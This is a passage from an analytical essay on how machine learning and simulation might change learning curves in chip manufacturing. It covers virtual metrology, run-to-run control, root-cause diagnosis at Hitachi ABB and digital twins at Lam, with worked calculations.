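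Some later evidence favors this emphasis on novelty. Lapré (2011), in *Inside the Learning Curve*, reviews two studies, one of bomber production and one of a tire cord factory, that compared cumulative output, time and the highest output so far as measures of experience. In both, the highest output so far was the best measure. A plant seems to learn most when it has to do something it has never done before. Two studies are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest a problem for AI in mature factories. If AI keeps a process stable, the plant will encounter fewer surprises and may learn less. Another study in Lapré's review found that the cumulative number of defective units explained learning better than the number of good ones.

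Arrow's theory takes the learning exponent as given, so it offers no direct way to change the slope. AI could extract more lessons from each unit, for example by analyzing sensor data that engineers have no time to read, which would shift the curve. It could also generate new problems to solve in simulation, so that learning would depend on computation as well as production.

Companies also learn deliberately, through engineering projects and training, which economists call induced learning. This matters especially for chips. In a 1998 study described by Lapré, Hatch and Mowery found that yield in the early stages of semiconductor manufacture rose with cumulative engineering work but not with cumulative volume. In mature processes, both mattered. The largest savings come during the early yield ramp, and AI can supply engineering work. A single increase in the amount of AI engineering per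 wafer would still only shift the learning curve down. To make the curve steeper, engineering work would have to keep growing faster than output.

More analysis does not always speed up learning. At the tire-cord factory, researchers classified 62 quality projects over a decade by whether they produced an explanation of a problem, a tested remedy, or both. Projects that produced both made waste fall faster, while those that produced only an explanation made it fall more slowly. Many of these untested explanations came from experts in central research, whose ideas were not ready for full-scale production. AI that proposes explanations faster than a factory can test them might also slow learning.

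### A long tail of rare situations

Production also teaches by exposing a factory to situations it has never met, such as a contaminated batch of chemicals or an unusual combination of worn parts. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, builds a theory on this. Experience is the set of situations that a learner has already mastered, and the remaining error is the probability that the next situation is not among them. If situation i occurs with probability p_i, and one encounter is enough to master it, the expected error after N units is the sum over all situations of

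p_i × (1 − p_i)^N

The shape of the curve depends on how common the different situations are. With 1,000 equally likely situations, each unit removes about 0.1% of the remaining error, so the error falls exponentially. The error follows a power law when a few situations are common and a long tail of others is rare.

Suppose that the probability of the i-th most common situation is proportional to i^(-(1 + β)). After N units, the factory has probably met every situation that occurs more often than about once in N units. The ones it has not met are those ranked beyond roughly N^(1/(1 + β)), and their combined probability falls as

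N^(-β/(1 + β))

If cost is proportional to error, this is Wright's law with b = β/(1 + β). The learning rate is 21% when β = 0.5 and 29% when β = 1. Since b is below 1, the learning rate stays below 50% however quickly the tail thins out.

A company could use AI to pool the records of ten similar fabs. Each fab would then learn from ten times as many encounters, which would cut the error by 54% if β = 0.5. But the tail would keep its shape, so pooling would again shift the curve without changing its slope. To change the slope, AI would have to make rare situations disproportionately rarer, perhaps through tighter control of materials and machines.

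Generalization could also change the slope of the learning curve. Novikov's theory assumes that the learner masters every situation separately, but an AI model that has seen one fault may recognize others like it. If the model always mastered ten similar faults at a time, the curve would shift without getting steeper. It would steepen if these groups were larger for rarer faults.

Choosing training examples deliberately could have a greater effect, because it can turn a power-law decline into an exponential one. In one of Novikov's examples, four situations occur with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. After 20 training examples in those proportions, the expected error is 2.4%, compared with 0.3% if all four situations are equally common in training. With just two examples, the natural proportions do better, because two examples cannot cover all four situations. A simulator or test line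 could present rare faults as often as common ones, if engineers know which faults to include.

Novikov also derives a power law by averaging many exponential curves. If each task improves by a constant percentage per trial, but some improve much faster than others, the average can follow a power law because the slow tasks make up most of it in later trials. Making every task improve ten times faster would shift this curve, while speeding up improvement most in the slowest tasks could steepen it.

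The resulting curves look alike, so, as Novikov argues, a company cannot identify the mechanism from the curve's shape. For example, a 21% learning rate fits k = 3, γ = 1 with d* = 3, or β = 0.5. To predict whether AI will change the slope, the company would need other data, such as how many methods its engineers try, how its process steps are linked and how often each fault occurs.

| Theory | What sets the slope | AI would bring a shift by | AI would bring a slope change by |
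|---|---|---|---|
| Random search (Muth) | k, how quickly cheaper methods become rarer | Testing more or better methods per unit | Raising tests per unit without end, or lowering k through diagnosis |
| Interacting parts (McNerney and colleagues) | γ × d*, the difficulty of improving parts and the links between them | Making more attempts per unit | Loosening links at the bottleneck, or lowering γ |
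| By-product of production (Arrow) | A fixed exponent | Extracting more lessons from each unit | Adding engineering work that keeps outgrowing output |
| Rare situations (Novikov) | β, how quickly the tail thins out | Pooling experience across factories | Thinning the tail, or choosing which situations to learn from |

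## Using machine learning to measure, control and diagnose wafer production

Engineers can learn from a wafer only if they can tell what happened to it. Machine learning can estimate wafer properties that nobody measured, correct the recipe for the next wafer, and trace a defect to the step that caused it.

Suppose, for example, that a tool should deposit a film 100 nanometers (nm) thick on a wafer. It heats the wafer in a sealed chamber, lets in gases that react on the wafer's surface, and stops after a set time. Residue on the chamber walls can slow the reaction, so the film may come out at 96 nm.

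### Estimating thickness from sensor data

While the tool runs, its sensors record temperature, pressure and gas flow many times a second, but the fab measures film thickness on only some of the wafers. Virtual metrology trains a model on those wafers to predict thickness from the sensor data, then applies it to the rest.

*Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Han, Lee and Ko, 2026) built such a model from records of Intel production wafers. The process deposits several layers of two kinds of film, A and B, in 35 substeps. With experts' help, the researchers picked 30 of more than 1,000 sensor readings, which gave about 1,050 traces per wafer across the 35 substeps. They took the true thickness from optical measurements at more than ten points on each wafer.

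A small neural network first condenses each trace into 64 numbers that describe its shape, such as a slow rise in pressure. For each film layer, the model weights the condensed traces and adds them up, and a second network predicts the layer's thickness from the sum. Training adjusts all these parts together to minimize the squared difference between predicted and measured thickness. The weighting is a form of "attention", the technique behind large language models, and the "graph" is the set of links between traces and layers.

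Fabs process wafers in batches called lots, and wafers from the same lot resemble each other. A model tested on wafers from lots it had trained on would therefore seem more accurate than it is. Han and colleagues kept each lot together when they split 804 wafers into 558 for training, 120 for choosing the best version of the model and 126 for the final test.

The accuracy measure is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared prediction error to the variance of the real values. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0. Averaged over four layers of film B, the full model scored 0.723, compared with 0.711 for an ordinary neural network with the same inputs and 0.706 for a version of the model without attention.

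Intel keeps the thicknesses confidential, so the paper gives no errors in nanometers, but their size relative to the normal spread between wafers can be calculated from R². The typical error is √(1 − R²) times that spread, or about 53% for the full model and 54% for the ordinary network. The sensor data thus removed roughly half of the uncertainty about an unmeasured wafer's thickness. The full model's more elaborate design added almost nothing, and with only 126 test wafers, its small advantage could easily be due to chance. Han and colleagues also did not test the simplest alternative, assuming that each wafer matches the last measured one from the same chamber.

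The weights may be more useful to engineers than the small gain in accuracy. The model relied most on temperature readings, mainly those from the first substeps, when temperature and pressure in the chamber are still changing. This fits what engineers know about how such films grow.

Data are scarcest early in a product's life, when a good model would be most useful. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) describes a model of a light-sensing transistor based on data from only about fourteen fabrication runs. It estimates the differences between groups of devices, so a single model can use data from all the runs.

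### Drift, new products and the need for real measurements

A virtual metrology model reflects the tool as it was during training, but parts later wear out, technicians replace them, and engineers change the recipe. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study by two Korean universities and Samsung Electronics, examines how much these changes reduce accuracy. The team used two etching datasets, with 899 and 5,798 wafers, and predicted the size of the etched features. They ordered the wafers by time, trained on the first quarter and kept the last 60% for a final test.

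Four models that stayed fixed after training did very badly on those last wafers. Seven of their eight R² scores were negative, which means that always guessing the average of the test wafers would have worked better. The eighth score was 0.04.

The paper's own method also keeps a simple linear model fixed, but adds two corrections and updates them after every wafer. One adjusts the influence of sensor features that tend to correlate with errors. The other keeps running averages of recent errors for each tool and chamber, and adds them to the next prediction. R² on the last wafers rose to 0.96 in the first data set and 0.21 in the second. Without the running averages, it dropped to −0.44 and −0.59, so the method's accuracy depended heavily on this very simple correction.

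The R² of 0.96 overstates the method's precision. In the first data set, the feature size changed abruptly, which made its spread more than five times as large as in an earlier test period. Any method that followed the change would get a high R², and another adaptive method reached 0.95. The typical error was about a quarter larger than in the earlier period, when R² was 0.19.

A more serious limitation is that the test supplied each wafer's true value right after the prediction. A fab that measured every wafer that quickly would have much less need for virtual metrology. If it measured only one wafer in 25, the corrections would come later and rest on less data, so accuracy would probably be between that of the fixed models and that of the updated one.

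Drift shows up as errors that keep the same sign. For example, the model might predict 100 nm for several wafers while the few real measurements are 98, 97 and 98 nm. An unfamiliar product causes a jump in errors on its first wafers, while errors for older products stay small. One reason is that film growth depends partly on the chip's layout, which the chamber's sensors do not record. *Advanced process control by machine learning-based virtual metrology* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2024) adds features from the chip's design files to the sensor data and updates the model when its errors grow. This made film thickness more consistent, though only in simulations.

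A fab can detect either problem only by comparing predictions with real measurements, so it has to keep taking some measurements. Jon Herlocker, who runs Tignis, an analytics business owned by the equipment maker Cohu, also expects that virtual metrology will never completely replace measuring tools. In Cohu's *Virtual Metrology In Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025), he attributes this to the almost unlimited number of changes in fab tools and the unique designs of chips and wafers. His view carries some weight because his company would benefit from claiming that virtual metrology can do more.

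Machine learning can also speed up real measurement. Rencker, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Image resolution enhancement for advanced semiconductor nodes*, using a microscope that scans a wafer's surface with a fine probe. When they scanned five to seven times faster than normal, they could still measure the height of the lines on the wafer accurately, but not their width or roughness. A neural network restored enough detail to make those measurements accurate again. Adapting it to lines with a different spacing took a quarter as much data as the original training. The researchers work for Nearfield Instruments, which makes such microscopes.

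### Correcting the recipe between wafers

A fab can use the thickness of one film to correct the recipe for the next. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *A survey of run-to-run control for batch processes*, trace this method, called run-to-run control, to the early 1990s. The tool's own controllers hold temperature, pressure and gas flow at their set values during a run, and a run-to-run controller changes the settings between runs.

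The basic algorithm assumes that

thickness = offset + b × time

where b is the growth rate, which engineers find by experiment, and the offset covers everything that drifts. After each wafer, the controller updates its estimate of the offset:

new estimate = λ × (measured thickness − b × time) + (1 − λ) × old estimate

The difference in the first brackets is the offset calculated from the latest wafer. Its weight in the new estimate is λ, a number between 0 and 1. The weight of older wafers shrinks by the same factor at every step, so the estimate is an exponentially weighted average. The next deposition time is (target − new estimate) / b.

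Suppose the target is 100 nm, the film grows by 2 nm per second, λ is 0.5 and the estimated offset is zero. The controller sets a time of 50 seconds. But residue in the chamber has changed the true offset to −4 nm, so the first film comes out at 96 nm. The next three would also come out at 96 nm if nobody changed the recipe. With the controller, the sequence is as follows.

| Wafer | Estimated offset before the run (nm) | Deposition time (s) | Thickness (nm) | Updated estimate (nm) |
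|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 96 | 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 0 = −2 |
| 2 | −2 | 51 | 98 | 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × (−2) = −3 |
| 3 | −3 | 51.5 | 99 | 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × (−3) = −3.5 |

The error halves with each wafer, and the fourth film will be 99.5 nm thick.

A λ of 1 would correct the whole error at once, but it would also adjust the next recipe for every random fluctuation. On a stable process with purely random variation, λ = 1 increases the spread of thickness by 41%, and λ = 0.5 increases it by 15%. Run-to-run control therefore reduces variation only where the process drifts.

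The basic algorithm also lags behind steady drift. If the offset falls by 1 nm with every wafer, a controller with λ = 0.5 eventually makes every film 2 nm too thin. Liu and colleagues describe an extended version that adds a second weighted average to track the trend and can eliminate this error.

Late measurements cause more trouble. If each result arrives three wafers late, the first four films in the example are all 96 nm thick. Delay can also make the controller unstable, so that each correction overshoots by more than the last. According to the equations in *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers* (Ai, Wong and Jang, 2015), a controller with λ = 0.5 and immediate measurements stays stable as long as the film grows less than four times as fast as the model assumes. A delay of one wafer lowers this limit to three times, and long delays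 bring it close to two.

Virtual metrology helps here by supplying an estimate as soon as the wafer leaves the chamber. But errors in the estimate also affect the controller's adjustments. If the target is 100 nm and the model overestimates thickness by 2 nm, the controller will settle on films that are really 98 nm thick, while the model predicts 100 nm for each one.

A real tool has many more settings than deposition time, and they affect each other. *AI驱动Run-to-Run智能工艺优化，赋能先进半导体装备提质增效* (2026), a Chinese-language guide from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, describes how AMEC, a Shanghai maker of etching tools, uses machine learning to tune them. Temperature control alone can involve dozens to hundreds of interacting variables. AMEC's system uses planned experiments to identify the settings that matter, and a model based on physics and past data to predict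 the results of new settings. A search program looks for the best recipe, and measurements from real wafers made with it are used to correct both the model and the next recipe. The system also adjusts a recipe in advance when measurements from an earlier step are off target.

According to AMEC's own figures, uniformity improved by more than 50% on average across several tool types and production lines, and by more than 88% in one typical case. Rework due to poor control fell by 30% to 50%. AMEC also reports that dozens of lines use the system in volume production, and that finding a recipe now takes seconds instead of weeks or months. The figure of seconds presumably covers only the computer search, because the recipe still has to run on real wafers.

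The figures suggest that control improved considerably on these tools, but the commission's guide does not define the uniformity measure, describe a comparison group or report any change in yield or cost. Rework is also only part of a fab's costs. If 2% of wafers needed rework at a step because of poor control, AMEC's improvement would lower that share to between 1% and 1.4%.

### Tracing defects back through hundreds of steps

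The controller in the example works because engineers know which step sets the film's thickness. But when a finished chip fails its electrical test, the cause could be in any of several hundred steps, and at each step the wafer may have gone through any one of several machines.

The best field test of machine learning for this problem took place at a Swiss factory of Hitachi ABB Power Grids, which makes chips for high-power equipment. *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022) covers 1,197 production batches, or about 1.8 million chips. The data for each batch include 3,614 readings from 200 processes and the final yield, which the company rescaled from 0 for the worst batch to 100 for the best to protect confidential information.

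They trained a model made of many decision trees to predict each batch's yield from its readings. They then used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide each prediction among the readings. A value of −5 means the reading lowered the batch's predicted yield by 5 points. They added up the sizes of these values within each process to rank all 200 processes by their influence on yield. An ion implantation process ranked first and an etching process second.

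Engineers could not change most of the critical readings directly, but they could choose which machines to use. The model linked low yields to particular implanters and etchers. To test this, the company split 24 wafers from one new batch into four groups of six and treated them identically except at the two suspect processes.

| Implanter | Etcher | Rescaled yield |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | Worst | 38.2 |
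| Best | Worst | 50.6 |
| Worst | Best | 85.7 |
| Best | Best | 86.0 |

The experiment confirmed that the etcher mattered greatly. Experts at the company attributed the damage to a loading mechanism that scratched the wafers, and suspected that the bad implanters shed particles. With a good etcher, changing the implanter added only 0.3 points, perhaps because the same chip cannot fail twice. A standard linear method had identified the implantation process but missed the etching process.

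The headline result, a 21.7% reduction in yield loss, is less certain than the differences between the four groups. It compares six wafers from one batch with average past production, and the gain was about 4 points over the past average of 82.1. Yields normally varied from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 12.3 points, so a single batch could easily beat the average by 4 points through luck. The comparison between the four groups within the batch is much stronger because the wafers shared all their other conditions.

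The company then applied the method to another product with an unexplained low yield. The model pointed to two etching processes that the company's usual tools had missed, and yield loss fell by 51.3% after engineers acted on this result. That figure compares February to June 2020 with the following two months, without a control group, so other changes may have contributed.

Senoner and colleagues cite estimates that chip yields typically lie between 85% and 95%. At a yield of 90%, cutting losses by 21.7% would lower the cost of a working chip by about 2%, and cutting them by 51.3% would lower it by about 5%. The same percentage cuts would lower costs far more early in a yield ramp, when most chips may fail.

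Shapley values work less well when a process has many steps, because they treat the readings as an unordered list of fixed length. Wafers follow routes of different lengths, wait for different amounts of time and sometimes repeat a step. *Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression* (Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that follows each wafer's route in order.

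The model represents each step as a list of numbers based on its tool, recipe and other labels. Steps with similar labels get similar numbers, so the model can combine evidence from nearly identical recipes. This helps during a yield ramp, when engineers try so many variations that a particular combination may occur on only one wafer. The model adds up the steps in order, accounting for the time between them. After each step, it predicts the wafer's final defect density, and the method attributes any change in the prediction to that step. If the predicted density is 0.12 defects per cm² after step 211 and 0.31 after step 212, the method attributes 0.19 defects per cm² to step 212.

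The researchers, then all at IBM, tested the method on 787 wafers from a research fab in Albany, New York. The correlation between predicted and actual defect density was 0.61 with their way of representing steps and 0.52 when the model treated every step as unrelated to the others. More process data and a better prediction model raised the correlation to 0.87. For one wafer with many defects, the predicted density jumped at two points in the route where the wafer had waited unusually long at certain tools.

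Miyaguchi and colleagues call the waits potential causes and report no experiment that shortened them. A wait can damage a wafer, for example by exposing its surface to air. But the wafers might also have waited because a tool was breaking down, and the faulty tool might have caused the defects, in which case shorter waits would not prevent them.

Confusing causes in this way is harder to notice than drift or an unfamiliar product, because the model's predictions can remain accurate. Engineers discover the mistake only when they act on the diagnosis and yield does not improve. Run-to-run control makes such mistakes more likely. In the example with steady drift, the controller lengthens the deposition time with every wafer, while thickness stays at 98 nm. A model trained only on those records would wrongly indicate that deposition time has no effect on thickness.

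Bohn and Lapré write in *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation* (2011) that fab engineers always test a solution in a controlled experiment before they put a repaired tool back into production. Machine learning can reduce the number of suspect processes from 200 to two, but engineers still need to run that experiment.

### How noise limits what experiments can show

Even a well-designed experiment can miss a real improvement if yields vary too much from wafer to wafer. In *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1995), Roger Bohn used detailed yield data from five plants to simulate the same controlled experiments in each and estimate how often engineers would reach the wrong conclusion. This noise was high in all but the best plants, so a plant with little noise could learn more from the same experiment.

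Suppose that engineers want to know whether a new recipe raises yield by 1 percentage point, and that yields normally vary between wafers with a standard deviation of 5 points. They make some wafers with the old recipe and an equal number with the new one. The number of wafers they need for each recipe is approximately

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (noise / gain)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. With noise of 5 points and a gain of 1 point, the engineers need 392 wafers per recipe. Halving the noise to 2.5 points cuts that to 98. If they used 98 wafers per recipe without reducing the noise, they would miss the improvement about 70% of the time.

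A fab that set aside 500 wafers a month for experiments could run about eight such comparisons a year at the higher noise level, and about 30 at the lower one. (The formula treats wafers as independent. Wafers from the same lot are not, so engineers often divide each lot between the recipes, as Hitachi ABB did.)

Run-to-run control can reduce the noise directly by correcting drift. Virtual metrology and diagnostic models can also help engineers subtract the effects of known differences between wafers, such as which chamber each one went through. To halve the noise in this way, a model would have to explain 75% of the variance in yield, using only conditions that the experiment does not change. Han and colleagues' score of 0.72 is close to that, but it was for predicting the thickness of a film, which is much easier than predicting the yield of a whole process.

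Engineers can avoid more of the noise by measuring an effect soon after the step that causes it. Bohn and Lapré describe a suspected fault in layer 10 of a 30-layer process that takes two days per layer. If engineers split a lot just before layer 10 and wait for the finished chips, they need 42 days, and variation from all 30 layers affects the result. Measuring right after layer 10 takes only a few days and, if every layer contributed equally and independently to the noise, would cut the noise to less than a fifth. Virtual metrology could supply more of these early results, provided engineers know which measurement predicts the final yield and no later step interacts with the change.

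The quality of a plant's experiments appears to matter a great deal in practice. At one semiconductor company in Bohn and Lapré's chapter, the cumulative output needed to raise yield by 10 points from its initial level ranged from under 10 to over 200 (in disguised units). Better systems for experiments and observation explained part of this difference, as did knowledge from other products and the resources available for experiments. The chapter does not separate the effects of these three factors.

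### Whether this changes the learning rate

Reducing noise once lowers cost but raises the learning rate only temporarily. In Muth's model of random search, with k = 3, halving the noise would let a fab test four times as many methods per wafer if wafer supply limits its experiments. Cost would end up 37% lower than it would otherwise be, and the learning rate would then return to 21%. Similarly, a new controller or virtual metrology model gives the fab a one-time increase in the information it gets from each wafer.

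In the same model, the learning rate would rise from 21% to 29% if noise fell by about 16% with each doubling of cumulative production. This could not continue for long if engineers judged their experiments by yield. On a wafer with 500 chips and an expected yield of 90%, chance alone makes yield vary by about 1.3 points, even under constant conditions. Noise that started at 5 points would fall to that level after seven or eight doublings.

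Noise has to fall somewhat just to maintain the old learning rate. After a fab fixes its largest problems, the remaining improvements are smaller. Detecting a half-point gain takes four times as many wafers as detecting a one-point gain, unless the noise also halves. Better AI tools could therefore keep learning from slowing down without ever making it faster than the historical norm.

Diagnosis has a better chance of changing the slope of the learning curve, because it could let engineers improve each step separately, which lowers k in the random-search model. The results at Hitachi ABB are a modest step in this direction, but they came from a few separate repairs, each of which can be made only once. In the Hitachi ABB model, 159 of the 200 processes had a negligible influence on yield, so after the first repairs there may have been few left that would have a large effect.

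## Simulating and designing before production

Virtual metrology and diagnostic models help engineers learn from wafers a fab has already made. Engineers could use simulation to learn some of the same lessons before the fab makes any wafers, but only if the simulated process behaves like the real one.

Gary Pisano of Harvard Business School studied this "learning before doing" in 1994, using 23 projects that developed production processes for drugs. In chemical synthesis, companies that did more laboratory research before moving to the factory finished development sooner. In biotechnology, where living cells make the drug, extra laboratory research did not save time. Pisano argued that chemists had enough theory to predict from laboratory results how a full-scale plant would perform, while growing cells in large tanks still depended more on experience than on theory.

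In chipmaking, well-known equations describe how light passes through a lithography machine, but the reactions on a wafer's surface inside an etching chamber are much harder to calculate. Y.J. Mii, one of TSMC's two chief operating officers, says engineers can't look up the solutions for a new process (Chen, 2026, *Advanced processes have no ready-made answers, says TSMC's COO*).

A simple calculation shows how much the quality of the theory matters. Suppose that the real quality of possible recipes follows a bell curve, and that engineers simulate many recipes and send the best-scoring one to the fab. On average, its real advantage over a typical recipe is

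correlation × highest of n random scores

where the correlation is between simulated and real quality, n is the number of recipes simulated, and the unit is one standard deviation of real quality. The highest of 1,000 random scores is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million is about 4.9.

| Correlation between simulated and real quality | Real gain from 1,000 simulated recipes | Real gain from 1 million simulated recipes |
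|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Testing ten recipes on real wafers, with perfect measurement, would give a gain of 1.5. A good simulator easily exceeds that, but one whose predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with real results gives slightly less, even after simulating a million recipes. Improving the simulator can triple the gain, while a thousand times more computation raises it by only half.

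### From a physics model to a real wafer

The newest process nodes use gate-all-around transistors, in which current flows through thin sheets of silicon, each surrounded by the gate that switches the current. The fab grows a crystal at each end of the sheets to carry current in or out. If the crystals grow too large, they touch those of neighboring transistors and cause a short circuit, and if they stay too small, they may not connect to the metal contact above.

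To find the right growth time, engineers start with a physics model that calculates the shape of the structure after each process step. Some of the model's numbers are uncertain, so they calibrate it on a few wafers. Suppose the crystals in the model grow sideways by 0.20 nm per second, or 12 nm in a minute. If microscope images of real wafers show 13.2 nm of growth after a minute, the engineers raise the rate to 0.22 nm per second. Lam Research, a large American maker of deposition and etching tools, describes this kind of calibration for the depth and width of etched silicon fins in *Process Model Precision*, and claims an accuracy of better than a nanometer.

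A detailed simulation can be too slow to repeat for every combination of settings. Engineers therefore run it perhaps a few thousand times and train a machine learning model, called a surrogate, to predict its results almost instantly. They then use a search program to look for settings that still work when every step is slightly off target. They make real wafers with the best settings and use any mismatch between the predicted and actual results in the next calibration.

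Wong (2026), in *AI and TCAD for Inverse Design and Defect Discovery*, criticizes many studies for claiming that a surrogate cuts a calculation from days to under a second while leaving out the computing needed to generate its training data. (TCAD, or technology computer-aided design, is the standard physics simulation of chip manufacture and devices.) A surrogate trained on 2,000 simulations saves computing only if the search needs more than 2,000 evaluations. A search over dozens of settings will easily need that many, but a check of a few alternatives won't.

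### Lam's virtual transistors and memory cells

Semiconductor Engineering's *Accelerating GAA Logic Yield Optimization With Digital Twins* describes how Lam applied these steps to the whole process for gate-all-around chips. Lam's engineers calibrated the digital twin to measurements from real wafers and defined more than ten kinds of failure, such as touching crystals and missing connections. They varied the process settings at random around their usual values and counted the failures. They then used a machine learning program to choose new target dimensions for the process steps to reduce all the failures at once.

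In the simulation, the share of structures with no failures rose from 1.6% to 87.2%. Shorts between the gate and the neighboring crystals fell from about 80% to nearly zero, and shorts between crystals of neighboring transistors fell from about 69% to about 4%.

These figures show why it helps to treat the failures together. If the failures were independent, eliminating only the most common one would have raised the pass rate from 1.6% to 8%. Eliminating both large ones would have raised it to about 25%, so the rest of the gain came from fixing the smaller problems.

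No fab would begin volume production with 98% of its structures failing, so engineers would have removed most of these failures in development even without the simulation. The improvement therefore shouldn't be counted as a 55-fold cut in the cost of a working chip, which is the cut that 18 doublings of cumulative output would bring at a 20% learning rate. The article also gives no results from wafers made with the new settings, and it covers only errors of shape or material, not failures caused by dust and other random particles. The practical gain is the number of wafers and weeks that the simulation saved. For Fabtex, Lam's commercial yield optimizer, Silicon Semiconductor's *Fabtex Yield Optimizer improves processes for high volume Manufacturing* puts the saving at "multiple weeks" on the way to a target yield, which would be valuable to a fab but is a one-time shift.

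Lam has used similar methods for DRAM. Each DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor, and a transistor connects the capacitor to a wire called the bitline. The fab makes the bitline's contact, the bitline and the capacitor's contact in three successive loops of steps, and an error in the first loop can cause a failure in the others. Using Lam's simulator, Qingpeng Wang varied the size, wall angle, position and roughness of the bitline contact, linked the changes to shorts and broken connections, and derived better specifications for the contact. Lam Research's *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield* (2026) combines a calibrated DRAM simulation with machine learning to find systematic failures with fewer wafer experiments.

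DRAM suits this approach because the same small cell repeats billions of times. A systematic error in one cell will probably recur across the chip, and engineers can find it by simulating a tiny area. Random defects don't repeat, so a fab still has to find them in production.

### When simulated experience misleads

A model can predict new simulations almost perfectly and still fail on real devices. Wong describes this in an experiment on diodes made of gallium oxide, a fairly new material for high-power electronics. The aim was to use a diode's current at different voltages to infer four of its properties: the thickness and doping (added impurities) of one layer, a property of the metal contact, and the temperature.

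The model was trained on simulated diodes and was very accurate on simulated diodes it had not seen. For real diodes, it predicted layers that were meters thick and more doping atoms than the material can hold. More training data from the same simulator would not have helped, because the simulations never included the noise and defect effects found in real measurements, such as a small current at zero voltage.

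Wong's team found that reducing each current curve to four numbers before making predictions brought all the results into a plausible range. Adding noise to the simulated curves gave roughly the right range of temperatures but not the right individual values. The best method that needed no expert knowledge was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each curve into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. It predicted temperature about as well as a model that used features chosen by experts.

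The amount of simulated data a surrogate needs also depends on what it predicts. In another of Wong's examples, a surrogate trained on 25 simulated transistors predicted the current at full gate voltage with an R² of 0.95, but its R² was only 0.43 for a measure of how much the voltage across the transistor weakens the gate's control. A model trained on 50 transistors reached 0.90 on that measure, even though the transistors' internal stress varied at random.

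Even a simulator with adjustable physics can go wrong. *Physics-Constrained Adaptive Neural Networks Enable Real-Time Semiconductor Manufacturing Optimization* (Guerrero, 2025) applies one to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. The machine projects a mask's pattern onto the wafer, but the image blurs, so the mask's pattern must be deliberately distorted to compensate. A neural network proposes a mask, and a simplified optical model calculates its image. Training adjusts both the network and five physical parameters, such as blur and contrast, to bring the calculated image closer to the desired pattern.

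Guerrero reports edge-position errors below 1 nm for 60% of the patterns. The method failed on a pattern for 3 nm chips, with fins 12 nm wide that repeat every 24 nm. The size of the error on that pattern is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. One passage describes an improvement from 16.8 to 2.65 nm, another gives 16.8 nm as the final error, and a chart lists the pattern among those below 1 nm.

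The paper attributes the failure to the limits of lithography itself, including random variation in the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. But random variation can't explain the failure, because Guerrero tested only computer-generated patterns and the optical model doesn't include it. Small features alone can't explain it either, because a memory pattern with equally small features reached about 0.5 nm.

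The fitted parameters suggest another explanation. For the fins, training set the blur to 21.8 nm, close to the highest value the model allowed and almost six times the 3.8 nm it found for several other patterns. A blur that wide would almost erase lines that repeat every 24 nm. Blur depends mainly on the machine and the coating, so it should not change this much between patterns. The parameter was probably compensating for an error elsewhere in the model. Any calibrated model can match the available measurements for the wrong reasons and then fail on a new design.

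### Virtual evidence as a scaling law

*Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious case for simulation. It argues that for decades the industry progressed by shrinking transistors and could learn through repeated experiments on wafers, but that these experiments have become a bottleneck at today's most advanced nodes. It concludes that progress will depend increasingly on how many physical trials companies can replace with trustworthy "virtual evidence" from simulations, surrogate models and virtual metrology.

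They expect this to happen in stages. Companies would first use virtual evidence for local decisions, such as which device designs to try, and only under conditions they already understand. Next they would connect their models of design, manufacture and packaging. Later they would rely on virtual evidence to judge whether a product is reliable enough to release, and keep physical tests for calibration, legal compliance and rare failures. The last stage would add common rules for tracing and securing the evidence.

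According to the paper, models need reliable estimates of their own uncertainty, because they often work well in familiar conditions but fail outside them. The models for different stages must also pass these estimates to each other, which today's separate tools rarely do. Companies also have to protect the data from tampering and limit the cost of computing. One typical failure Wang and colleagues list is a model that works in one fab but not in another.

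A fab that makes fewer experimental wafers has less data to update its models and notices drift later. Replacing 90% of physical trials with simulation could therefore make the simulation less trustworthy, unless the remaining 10% are unusually informative.

Wang and colleagues support their argument with many examples, but they do not fit a scaling law to data or give an equation for one. To illustrate what their idea would mean for the learning curve, suppose that each improvement requires a fixed number of trials and that simulation can replace a share s of them. The same number of wafers then supports 1/(1 − s) times as many improvements. If s is 90%, each wafer yields ten times as much learning, and cost undergoes the same one-time 52% fall as in the earlier example.

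To raise the learning rate from 20% to 30%, the share of trials that still need wafers would have to fall by about a third with every doubling of output. A share that started at 10% would have to fall to 1.3% after five doublings and 0.16% after ten. The last trials to stop needing wafers would probably be the hardest to simulate, and Wang and colleagues expect some physical testing to remain. If 1% of trials always needed wafers, learning per wafer could rise at most 100-fold.

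A simulator could help more from one chip generation to the next, because a well-calibrated physics model could preserve some of the experience that DRAM makers mostly lost between generations. Each new generation could then start at a lower cost. Each reduction in starting cost would be a one-time shift, but together they could make the long-run curve across generations steeper. That depends on how much of the old physics still holds at the new node.

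### Whether the learning curve collapses

In their Wall Street Journal article, Rosenthal and Zuckerman go further than Wang and colleagues and expect simulation to produce, in weeks or even hours, knowledge that once took decades to gain. Their example is supply-chain planning, in which a company tests decisions about capacity, warehouse space and routes in advance. Much of a supply chain can be described by recorded distances, prices and delivery times, so it is easier to simulate than a new etching process.

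Even if they are right about simulation, "collapse" is a confusing description of what would happen to the curve. Suppose simulation gives a company as much experience as making E real units. Wright's law then becomes

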